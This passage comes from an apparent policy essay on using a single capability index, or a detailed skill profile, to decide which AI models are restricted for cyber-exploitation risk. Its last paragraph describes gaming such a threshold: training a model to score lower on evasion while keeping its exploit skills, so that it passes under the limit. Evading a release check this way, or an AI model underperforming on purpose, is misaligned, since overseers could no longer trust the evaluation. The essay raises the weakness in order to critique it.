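| 0.9 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 13% |

With a correlation of 0.9, the cautious threshold catches nearly every model of concern, but it also restricts twice as many models. A developer depends even less on precise scores if it plans as though every new model could reach the threshold, as OpenAI describes in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.

Simple rules are also easier to enforce. Anterola and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no trigger, such as whether a model can complete a range at all, is harder to dispute than a 5% cut-off, because nobody has to defend the choice of number. A company would find it harder to evade a rule based on one published number than one based on a profile with many entries. Even a developer with a detailed profile still has to decide whether to release the model.

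These arguments are weaker for models with unusual skills. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of which AI models academic papers evaluate, quotes Epoch AI's warning that specialised models may get low scores on its general index "despite being very capable within their domain". A different index might not solve the problem. When the study repeated its three main analyses with two other measures of overall capability, one of the findings did not hold under one of the measures.

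The correlation is also likely to be lower among leading models because they differ less in general ability, so the second row of the table may describe them better than the first. In that case, flagging the top 20% would still miss about one in eight of the models that are best at exploitation.

Lowering the cut-off further would soon restrict models that are strong at neither skill. A cut-off of 0.70 on the average score would flag both P and Q, but it would still miss a model that scored 1.0 on exploitation and 0.3 on evasion. To catch every model that scored at least 0.9 on exploitation, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to 0.45, because such a model could score zero on evasion. That cut-off would also restrict a model that scored only 0.45 on both skills.

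An index may also become less reliable once release decisions depend on it. A developer could bring a model's average under the limit by training it to do worse at evasion while leaving its exploit skills intact. The model would still be just as useful to an attacker who needed only the exploits.
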